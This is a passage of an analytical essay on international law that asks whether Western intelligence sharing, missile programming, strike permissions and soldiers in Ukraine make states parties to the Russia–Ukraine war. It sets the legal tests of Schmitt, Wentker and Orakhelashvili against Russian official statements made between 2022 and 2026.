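Schmitt based his test on the ICRC's work on when foreign forces that support a government against rebels become parties to that conflict. The ICRC distinguished help that directly affects the enemy's ability to fight from help that only builds up the recipient's forces. Tristan Ferraro, an ICRC lawyer, counted "intelligence used immediately in the conduct of hostilities" as direct help. ICRC lawyers have suggested that similar reasoning could apply to wars between states, but no treaty establishes this.

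In 2023, Wentker similarly thought there was "a good case" that the United States already met his conditions. He argued that locating and verifying a target is part of attacking it, and that the reported cooperation gave Washington a significant role in Ukrainian decisions. In *Joining in Wars* (Articles of War, 2024), he added that routinely supplying intelligence, for example under a standing agreement, would not meet those conditions.

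Suppose that Ukraine wants to destroy bombers at an airfield 200 kilometres inside Russia. Foreign help could take four forms:

- **A general picture.** The Americans tell Kyiv that two bomber regiments have moved south and how many aircraft they have.
- **Coordinates.** They send the positions of six bombers from an image taken an hour ago. Ukraine decides whether to fire.
- **A joint choice.** American and Ukrainian officers compare three airfields and agree on this one.
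- **Programming.** British soldiers plan the route and load it into the missile.

| Help with the airfield strike | Schmitt | Wentker | Orakhelashvili |
|---|---|---|---|
| General picture | Not a party | Not a party | Not a party |
| Coordinates of the bombers | Party, if meant for this attack | Probably a party | Not a party |
| Joint choice of target | Party | Party | Not a party |
| Foreign soldiers program the missile | Party | Party | Unclear |

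Supplying coordinates is the hardest case. Wentker also requires the supplier to have some part in deciding how the operation is run. A single message that Ukraine is free to ignore is weak evidence of that. A daily exchange in which Ukraine asks about a target, the Americans check the coordinates and Ukraine then fires is much stronger evidence. Schmitt's test depends on what the Americans intended. If Washington really did not intend its information to help sink the *Moskva*, that episode did not make it a party to the war under his test.

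Orakhelashvili would ask whose attack it was. As long as Ukraine decides how to use what it receives, he regards the supplier as an accomplice at most, however close its help is to the fighting. That makes sense for supplying coordinates, but it's less convincing when the supplier and Ukraine choose a target together, because the decision is then no longer only Ukraine's. His test gives no clear answer when foreign soldiers prepare a weapon that Ukrainians release, because the foreign soldiers are doing part of the attack but may never confront a Russian soldier.

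Whether those soldiers plan a route in England or in Kyiv makes no legal difference. If British instructors had only taught Ukrainians to plan it, that would be ordinary training. Checking each finished plan would fall somewhere between training and planning, and the leaked call does not rule this out.

The disagreement persists because the law does not say how close to the harm a state's contribution has to be to make it a party. Marko Milanovic, another specialist in intelligence sharing, also distinguishes between kinds of intelligence, according to Opinio Juris' *Intelligence Sharing and Ukraine* (2022), but he has objected that Wentker's test relies on unstated value judgements about closeness. Wentker largely accepted the point in a discussion of *Party Status to Armed Conflict in International Law*, admitting that theories of causation had been little help and that the answers remain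 "approximate". Paul Berman, a British government lawyer writing in a personal capacity in EJIL: Talk!'s *Party Status to Armed Conflict*, was more concerned that a government may be right that it is not a party, but that this is of limited use if its adversary disagrees and acts accordingly.

Schmitt's test seems too broad in one respect, because it would also cover intelligence that lets Ukrainian forces quickly escape a particular Russian strike. An American officer who warned a Ukrainian battery to move because a missile was coming could make the United States a party without harming any Russian. But he and Wentker have the better argument about coordinates and joint target selection. If Entous's account is right, the United States probably was a party to the war for at least some of the time. Schmitt regards the help as lawful collective self-defence whether or not it made the United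 States a party.

### Why permission is not participation

Putin treated permission to use the missiles as the same decision as providing data and programming. Permission lifts a condition that the supplier attached to its weapons, but it does not locate a target or guide a missile. ABC News' *NATO military chair, others back Ukraine's use of long range weapons* reports that in September 2024 the chief of the Czech general staff said his country put no such restrictions on Ukraine. The lack of restrictions did not give Czech officers a part in any strike. A state could also forbid the use of its missiles in Russia while helping Ukraine aim its own drones there.

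NATO's legal adviser has likewise said that supplying equipment is neither a use of force against Russia nor participation in hostilities, according to UATV's *Military Aid to Ukraine Does Not Mean NATO Is at War*. That is correct about equipment, but it only partly addresses Putin's complaint, which was about intelligence and personnel.

A supplier that approves strikes one at a time can come close to participating in them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that the Pentagon was reviewing Ukrainian requests to fire ATACMS into Russia and had used the process to block them. An official who approves a strike on a named airfield on a given night has some say in the operation. Approval alone would not meet Wentker's first condition, a direct connection to the harm, but approval together with the coordinates probably would.

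### The strikes of November 2024 and Russia's response

Washington did not announce a decision in September. Kirby said the White House took Putin's comments seriously, but that "it is not something that we haven't heard before". According to Russia Matters' summary of a BBC report, American officials feared an attack on a transit point for the missiles, such as an airbase in Poland. At the end of October, Putin told state television that he hoped the West had "heard" him (The Moscow Times, *Putin Says Hopes West 'Heard' Warning Over Long-Range Strikes*, 2024).

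In mid-November President Biden authorised Ukraine to fire ATACMS into Russia. Ukraine fired them on 19 November, probably at an arsenal near Karachev in the Bryansk region, according to The Insider. Storm Shadows hit a command post in the Kursk region within two days. In *Statement by the President of the Russian Federation*, Putin (2024) acknowledged deaths and injuries there but said the commanders were unharmed. He added that such weapons could not affect the course of the fighting.

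Russia's response had three elements. The first, which it had been preparing for months, was a change to its nuclear doctrine, the document that sets out when it might use nuclear weapons. Putin proposed the change on 25 September. Under it, aggression by a non-nuclear state "with the participation or support of a nuclear state" would count as a joint attack, DW's *Russia* (2024) reported. He signed the new doctrine on 19 November, the day of the first ATACMS strike.

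The doctrine's wording is much broader than any legal test of who is a party, since "support" could mean a delivery of shells. But the doctrine allows a nuclear response to a joint attack only if one of its separate conditions is also met, such as a conventional attack that critically threatens Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity. The previous version required a threat to the state's existence. The doctrine is a statement of policy and does not change the legal position of the United States.

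On 21 November Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, without a nuclear warhead at a missile factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. American officials identified it as a modified version of the RS-26, a prototype intercontinental missile, according to OSW's *Kremlin escalates threats against the West* (2024). Putin called the launch a combat test and said no existing defence could stop the weapon. The missile's range covers most of Europe, so using it also sent a message to NATO.

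That evening Putin made his broadest claim: "We consider ourselves entitled to use our weapons against military facilities" of countries that allow their weapons to be used against Russian facilities. He repeated that the strikes were impossible without experts from the countries that made the missiles, but he based the right to retaliate on those countries' permission for the strikes, which was the weakest part of his September argument. Giving permission is not an armed attack, and he did not invoke self-defence.

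Putin also promised to respond to escalation "in mirror-like manner". The closest equivalent to Western policy would have been to do what he had threatened in June and give weapons to someone else to fire at Western targets. A Russian missile strike on a British base would go well beyond anything Britain had done with Storm Shadow missiles, even if British soldiers had programmed them.

| | Warning, 12 September | Response, November |
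|---|---|---|
| Status of NATO countries | Would be "at war with Russia" | The war had "assumed elements of a global nature" |
| Action | "Appropriate decisions" | New nuclear doctrine; Oreshnik fired at Ukraine |
| Attack on supplying states | Not mentioned | Claimed as a right, but not carried out |

Putin's phrase "appropriate decisions" was vague enough that he could say he had kept his word. But he had also said clearly that permission for long-range strikes would mean NATO countries were fighting Russia, and he did not act on that claim. If they had been fighting Russia from 19 November, their bases and troops would have been military objectives under humanitarian law, yet Russia responded by bombing Dnipro, in Ukraine. NATO's commitment to mutual defence may have deterred Russia, or Putin may never have believed his own claim.

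The *Washington Post* reported in September 2024 that Russian officials thought nuclear threats no longer frightened anyone and that Putin might be looking for a more limited response. In *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 22, 2024*, Evans, Harward and colleagues (2024) could not verify the newspaper's sources, but judged that such threats were meant to delay Western decisions. The two months between Putin's warning and Biden's authorisation are consistent with that, though Washington had been hesitating for much longer. Ukraine kept firing Western missiles into Russia, and in October 2025 its general staff announced that Storm Shadows had hit a chemical plant in Bryansk.

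## Medvedev and the Foreign Ministry: from warning to accusation

In 2024 Putin warned that Western countries would be fighting Russia if they allowed long-range strikes. By November 2026 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, was saying that the West had already participated directly in the war, a claim Medvedev had been making for two years.

| Date | Speaker | Act named | Accused | Threat |
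|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2022 | Lavrov | Supplying weapons, training soldiers | United States and NATO | None |
| 16 December 2022 | Medvedev | Large arms deliveries | NATO | None made outright |
| May 2024 | Medvedev | Controlling long-range missiles, sending troops | NATO countries | Destruction of Western weapons in and outside Ukraine; nuclear strikes |
| 22 November 2024 | Medvedev | Identifying targets, guiding missiles | NATO countries | "Nothing can be excluded" |
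| December 2024 | Medvedev | Decisions on military aid | Officials of NATO countries | Attacks on the officials |
| 17 July 2025 | Medvedev | Missile launches, satellite intelligence | The West | Pre-emptive strikes "if necessary" |
| April 2026 | Medvedev | Making drones for Ukraine | European countries | Strikes on the factories |
| 22 July 2026 | Lavrov | Intelligence, Starlink | United States | None |
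| 14 August 2026 | Lavrov | Intelligence, organising strikes | United States | Tougher attacks on Western supplies |
| 27 August 2026 | Zakharova | British missiles fired at Russia | Britain | Strikes on British military targets in and outside Ukraine |
| 17 November 2026 | Lavrov | Soldiers in Ukraine, target designation, satellite data | France and unnamed others | None |

Russia's claims did not escalate steadily from warning to accusation. Lavrov had already told a news conference in December 2022 that the United States and NATO were directly participating in the war. He cited arms deliveries and the training of Ukrainian soldiers in countries such as Britain and Germany, neither of which makes a state a party to the war. In 2026 he named acts that might make a state a party, and he took the complaint to the governments concerned.

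### Medvedev's changing grounds

On 16 December 2022 Medvedev asked on Telegram whether NATO's "hybrid war" amounted to entering the war, and whether large arms deliveries could count as an attack on Russia. He answered neither question, but he mocked NATO leaders for "squawking" that they were not at war (TASS, *Medvedev casts doubt on NATO's assertions that US-led bloc not at war*).

He then listed what he considered lawful targets, which included not only enemy troops and their equipment, which are uncontroversial, but also the enemy's political leaders, energy facilities and any factory that even partly fulfils military contracts. Political leaders are civilians unless they belong to the military chain of command or take a direct part in hostilities, and a power station is a lawful target only if it meets both conditions of Article 52(2). Russia had been bombing Ukraine's power grid for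 two months by then, so the list also served to defend those attacks.

The list ended with the armed forces of countries that had *officially* entered the war as the enemy's allies, and facilities in those countries. No NATO country had done that. Requiring official entry is legally wrong, since whether a state is a party to a war depends on facts, not announcements, but this criterion was narrower than anything Medvedev said later.

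At the end of May 2024, after several governments had let Ukraine use their weapons against targets in Russia, Medvedev accused NATO countries of directly controlling the long-range missiles. Putin made his argument about flight assignments more than three months later. Medvedev said Russia would destroy such weapons inside and outside Ukraine, and that he was not bluffing about nuclear strikes. Kyiv Post, which reported the message, had counted more than 50 nuclear warnings from him in one year. Earlier that month he had threatened London, Paris and Washington with nuclear strikes if Western troops went to Ukraine, where Britain had already acknowledged having a few soldiers.

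On 22 November 2024, the day after Putin claimed a right to hit the military facilities of supplying countries, Medvedev told the Al Arabiya television channel that NATO countries "have in fact joined the conflict". His reason was much better than the one he had suggested in 2022. According to TASS's *Any escalation scenario possible in Ukraine conflict* (2024), he said they were fighting with more than weapons and money, because they "identify targets in Russia and guide US-and European-made missiles". He gave no evidence for either claim. Schmitt and Wentker think that identifying a target for a particular strike can make a state a party. The claim about guiding is weaker, at least for ATACMS, which steers itself once Ukrainians have fired it.

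On 17 December 2024, Ukraine's security service killed Lieutenant General Igor Kirillov, the commander of Russia's nuclear, biological and chemical defence forces, with a bomb in Moscow. The London *Times* called the killing a legitimate act of defence. Medvedev replied that, by the same logic, every NATO official involved in decisions on military aid was a legitimate target for "the Russian state and all Russian patriots", and he hinted that the newspaper's journalists might be targets too.

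The logic is not the same, because Kirillov was a serving general of a state at war, while an official in Berlin who approves a delivery of shells is a civilian and would remain one even if Germany became a party. Humanitarian law also gives private "patriots" no licence to kill. The Western replies collected in RFE/RL's *EU Foreign Policy Chief Brushes Aside Russian 'Threats'* treated the post as intimidation. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said "it is meant to scare us", and the British foreign secretary called it a "gangster threat".

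In July 2025, just after Donald Trump gave Putin 50 days to agree to peace, Medvedev described the conflict as a proxy war that was "in essence" a full-scale one, citing "launches of Western missiles, satellite intelligence, etc." He denied that Russia planned to attack NATO, but said it should launch pre-emptive strikes if the West escalated further. The Kremlin neither endorsed nor disowned the threat. Asked about the remarks, it said Medvedev had expressed his own opinion and that his concern about Europe's "confrontational" mood was justified, the Cyprus Mail reported. The term "proxy war", which the Trump administration also used, does not determine whether the West is a party to the conflict.

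In April 2026 the Russian Defence Ministry published the addresses of companies in Europe that make drones or drone parts for Ukraine. It said the European public should know where these plants were and understand the causes of the threats to its safety. Medvedev went further, describing the addresses on X as a list of "potential targets for the Russian armed forces". He said the timing of any strikes depended on what came next.

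A drone factory contributes to military action, but Russia would still have to justify a strike on it under the UN Charter, as with the Polish depot discussed earlier. Andrew Korybko, a Moscow-based analyst, wrote in Asia Times that he doubted strikes were coming. He thought the ministry more likely wanted to show that Russian intelligence had penetrated Ukraine's supply chains, though he also raised the possibility that activists or recruited saboteurs would use the addresses. Korybko also argued that Medvedev's rank does not prove he speaks for Putin, and that the hardliners' proposals have generally not become policy.

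### Questions for Washington, a threat for London

Lavrov's words carry more legal weight than Medvedev's. On 22 July 2026, after meetings with Southeast Asian governments in Manila, he said that Washington was directly taking part in aiming Ukrainian strikes at targets in Russia, including civilian ones. *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* (2026), the Russian government's newspaper, reported that he was referring to the supply of intelligence: "the Starlink system and much else". But Starlink is a communications network, not a source of intelligence.

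The next day Lavrov met the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, for 35 minutes. The Russian Foreign Ministry called it a "detailed exchange of views", according to Meduza's *Russian Foreign Minister Lavrov and U.S. Secretary of State Rubio meet* (2026).

In mid-August Lavrov told state television that Russia had sent the State Department questions about intelligence and about what he called the much deeper American involvement in "organizing and executing strikes" on civilian targets far inside Russia. Ynetnews' *Russia accuses US of helping Ukraine strike its territory* (2026) reported that he was waiting for an answer and that Washington had no immediate comment. Sending questions makes more sense with a government whose role is uncertain than with an enemy, because that government's status depends on exactly what it did.

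The complaint about civilian targets concerns responsibility for assisting an unlawful act, which is a separate question from whether the West is a party to the war. Lavrov's wording does not establish that the targets were civilian. A refinery that supplies the Russian army with fuel can be a military objective.

He also promised "much tougher" methods against Western supplies to the Ukrainian military. Humanitarian law already allowed Russia to bomb a shipment of shells in Ukraine, so this threat added little.

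A week before the interview, TASS had carried a more specific accusation. Anonymous Russian hackers said they had obtained documents in which a specialist linked to NATO intelligence gave Ukraine's security service the coordinates of oil terminals in the Leningrad and Kaliningrad regions and of a Gazprom gas tanker. Ukraine had attacked the terminals in July. The allegation is unverified, and Xinhua's *Russian hackers claim to have evidence of NATO's involvement in attacks* (2026) attributes all of it to the hackers and TASS. Even if the documents are genuine, the terminals' coordinates alone might have contributed very little to the attack, because oil terminals do not move and anyone can find them on a map, though a tanker's current position would be more useful.

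On 24 August Britain announced that it would give Ukraine access to classified technology so that Ukraine could build its own Storm Shadow missiles. France had already agreed to license the technology. On 27 August Maria Zakharova, the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, said Britain and France were "playing with fire", and that Russia could strike British military targets inside and outside Ukraine if Ukraine hit Russia with British missiles. The ministry had given the British ambassador much the same warning in May 2024.

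Her grounds were weaker than Putin's in 2024. He had alleged that NATO soldiers programmed the missiles, while she objected to where they came from. If Ukraine learns to build Storm Shadow and plan its flights, Britain will be less involved in each strike.

On the same day, Peskov dismissed American media reports that Russia might attack a NATO country as "scare-story material" that had nothing to do with Russia's intentions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Russia threatens UK military targets while Kremlin denies intent to attack NATO*. The two statements are compatible if Zakharova's was conditional and Peskov's described current plans. But Ukraine had been firing British missiles into Russia since November 2024, so her condition was not hypothetical.

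### The French soldiers in Ukraine

On 16 November 2026 the French state-owned radio station RFI reported that French soldiers had been working in Ukraine for months. They belonged to a structure called Volia, Ukrainian for "will" or "freedom" (Ruitenberg, 2026, *French troops operating in non-combat roles in Ukraine, broadcaster RFI reports*). According to Blick's *Des soldats français opèrent depuis plusieurs mois en Ukraine* (2026), they trained Ukrainian soldiers and maintained equipment, reportedly under a French general.

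Lavrov was in Manila again the next day, for the East Asia Summit. Vesti (2026), the Russian state broadcaster's news site, quotes him as saying that foreign soldiers had probably been in Ukraine for more than half a year, "and not only French". Moscow had warned the countries concerned that this was no longer support for Ukraine but "direct participation in the war". Putin used the same Russian phrase, *pryamoye uchastiye*, in 2024. Lavrov compared the soldiers' presence to Western help with choosing targets and to the supply of satellite data, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday, *Why France is sending soldiers into Ukraine and how Russia is responding* (2026).

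He was treating three kinds of help as equivalent. Choosing a target for a particular attack is the most serious. Providing satellite data is more serious the more specific the data is. Repairing howitzers and training people to use them, which the reporters had asked about, is the least serious.

At the press conference where he made this accusation, Lavrov also warned that stationing European contingents in Ukraine *would* mean direct entry into an armed conflict with Russia, according to Life.ru (2026). He may distinguish a few specialists from a formal deployment. If so, by "direct participation" he must mean something less than being in the war, and he is not claiming that France is already a party to it.

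Zakharova did not make that distinction. She said Moscow would regard any foreign troops in Ukraine as legitimate targets and left the response to the Russian military.

The French government confirmed that it sends soldiers to Ukraine but called Lavrov's description of them "absurd", according to Euronews' *France rejects Lavrov's claims of direct involvement in Ukraine war* (2026). Alice Rufo, the deputy defence minister, said that a few soldiers and armaments engineers occasionally went to maintain complex equipment, such as Mirage fighters and Caesar howitzers, and to give training on it. She said they worked "a very long way from the front line". She was also answering a French politician who had immediately spoken of "co-belligerence", according to Stan's *Explicațiile Parisului despre militarii săi din Ucraina* (2026).

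Rufo said that "since we are not at war with Russia", these "are not combat units". This argument is backwards, because whether France is at war depends on what its soldiers do. Their distance from the front doesn't settle the question either.

Her description of the work is a better defence because, if it is accurate, the soldiers do not meet Wentker's conditions, let alone Orakhelashvili's. RTL's *Présence de militaires français en Ukraine* (2026) likewise concluded that the answer depends mainly on how deeply the French are involved. Some tasks would be harder to classify. Overhauling a Mirage's engine is ordinary maintenance, but a French technician who armed the aircraft for an attack planned that night would be doing something closer to refuelling a bomber on its way to a target. Rufo gave neither numbers nor a detailed list of tasks.

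Zakharova's claim about "any foreign troops" is too broad, even if some of the French could lawfully be attacked. A workshop full of howitzers is a military objective whoever works there, and Russia may bomb it, subject to the usual limits on civilian harm. The law says little about soldiers of a state that is not a party to the war. But if France is not a party, its soldiers are not enemy forces, and it would be hard to justify aiming a Russian missile at them in a Lviv hotel merely because they were French soldiers.

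### Russian conduct and motives

Moscow has not acted as if it were at war with the countries it accuses. It has not openly attacked a NATO state, although Western governments blame it for arson and sabotage in Europe. The CIA's director visited Moscow in the week of Zakharova's threat to Britain. In November, Russian, Ukrainian and American negotiators held two days of talks in Abu Dhabi, which a Putin aide called useful, according to a report on the site of the Bosnian broadcaster Federalna, which also published *Lavrov tvrdi da su francuski i drugi zapadni vojnici već mjesecima prisutni* (2026). On the day Lavrov spoke in Manila, Vesti reported that Putin would soon meet Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

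The officials may believe the legal claim. That would explain why Lavrov and Medvedev keep returning to targeting, the form of help most likely to make a state a party to the war, but not why Medvedev also treats arms deliveries, aid decisions and drone factories as decisive. The reported threats also did not rely on Article 51, the self-defence provision Russia would need to justify a strike on Britain. That article requires states to report self-defence measures to the Security Council.

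Deterrence fits the threats better. Medvedev's post of May 2024 followed permission to strike Russia, and Zakharova's warning came three days after the Storm Shadow announcement. The threats have not deterred Europe much. Rufo told French lawmakers that France was "accelerating" its support. They may have had more effect on Elon Musk than on governments, since he worried that strikes would make Starlink "fair game".

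Moscow's different treatment of Washington and London points to bargaining. Lavrov said the United States was deeply involved in organising attacks on Russia, a graver charge than any Zakharova made about British missiles. Yet Moscow gave Washington a questionnaire and threatened British bases. If legal status decided the tone, Washington should have received the harsher response. Moscow wanted the Americans as mediators, and Lavrov said in the same August interview that Putin was willing to receive Trump's envoys. A complaint about intelligence also gives Russia something to ask for in a settlement. The timing of the November accusation is weaker evidence, because Lavrov was responding to a French radio report.

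Some of these statements are surely meant for Russians, who can see refineries burning in the fifth year of a war against a smaller neighbour. Fighting all of NATO is a less embarrassing explanation for this than failing to beat Ukraine, and Lavrov made his August accusation on state television. But two of Medvedev's statements were mainly for foreigners. He published his remark about the drone plants on X, which Russia has blocked since 2022, and made his November 2024 claim on an Arabic-language channel.

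### The same standard applied to Russia's own partners

Russia has been fairly consistent about North Korea. After months of evasion, it acknowledged in April 2025 that North Korean soldiers had fought in the Kursk region, and it defended their presence by citing a mutual defence treaty.

Iran is a more awkward case for Russia's argument. In October 2022 the White House said that Iranian personnel were in Crimea, helping Russian crews operate Iranian attack drones. Moscow denied using Iranian drones at all. If the American account is right, the Iranians were doing at least as much as Rufo says the French do, so by Lavrov's standard Iran was directly participating in the war. The White House also has a consistency problem, because its spokesman, John Kirby, said at the time that Tehran was directly engaged on the ground.

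Satellite data presents the same difficulty. In January 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned Spacety China, a commercial satellite company, for providing radar images of Ukraine to support the Russian mercenary group Wagner. A sale by a company is not automatically an act of its state, but Vorontsov's complaint about "quasi-civilian" satellites would apply to Spacety's satellites as much as to Maxar's.

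The closest parallel is Russia's reported help to the Houthi movement in Yemen. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2024 that Russia had provided targeting data, passed on through members of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which the Houthis used to attack ships in the Red Sea with missiles and drones. The newspaper relied on a person familiar with the matter and two European defence officials, all unnamed, so the report is credible but not proof. If it is right, Russia gave the Houthis the kind of help that Lavrov calls direct participation when Ukraine receives it. Western governments cannot apply different standards to the two cases either. They can argue that Ukraine is defending itself and the Houthis were attacking merchant ships, but that argument is about who may lawfully use force, and targeting data is part of the attack in both cases.
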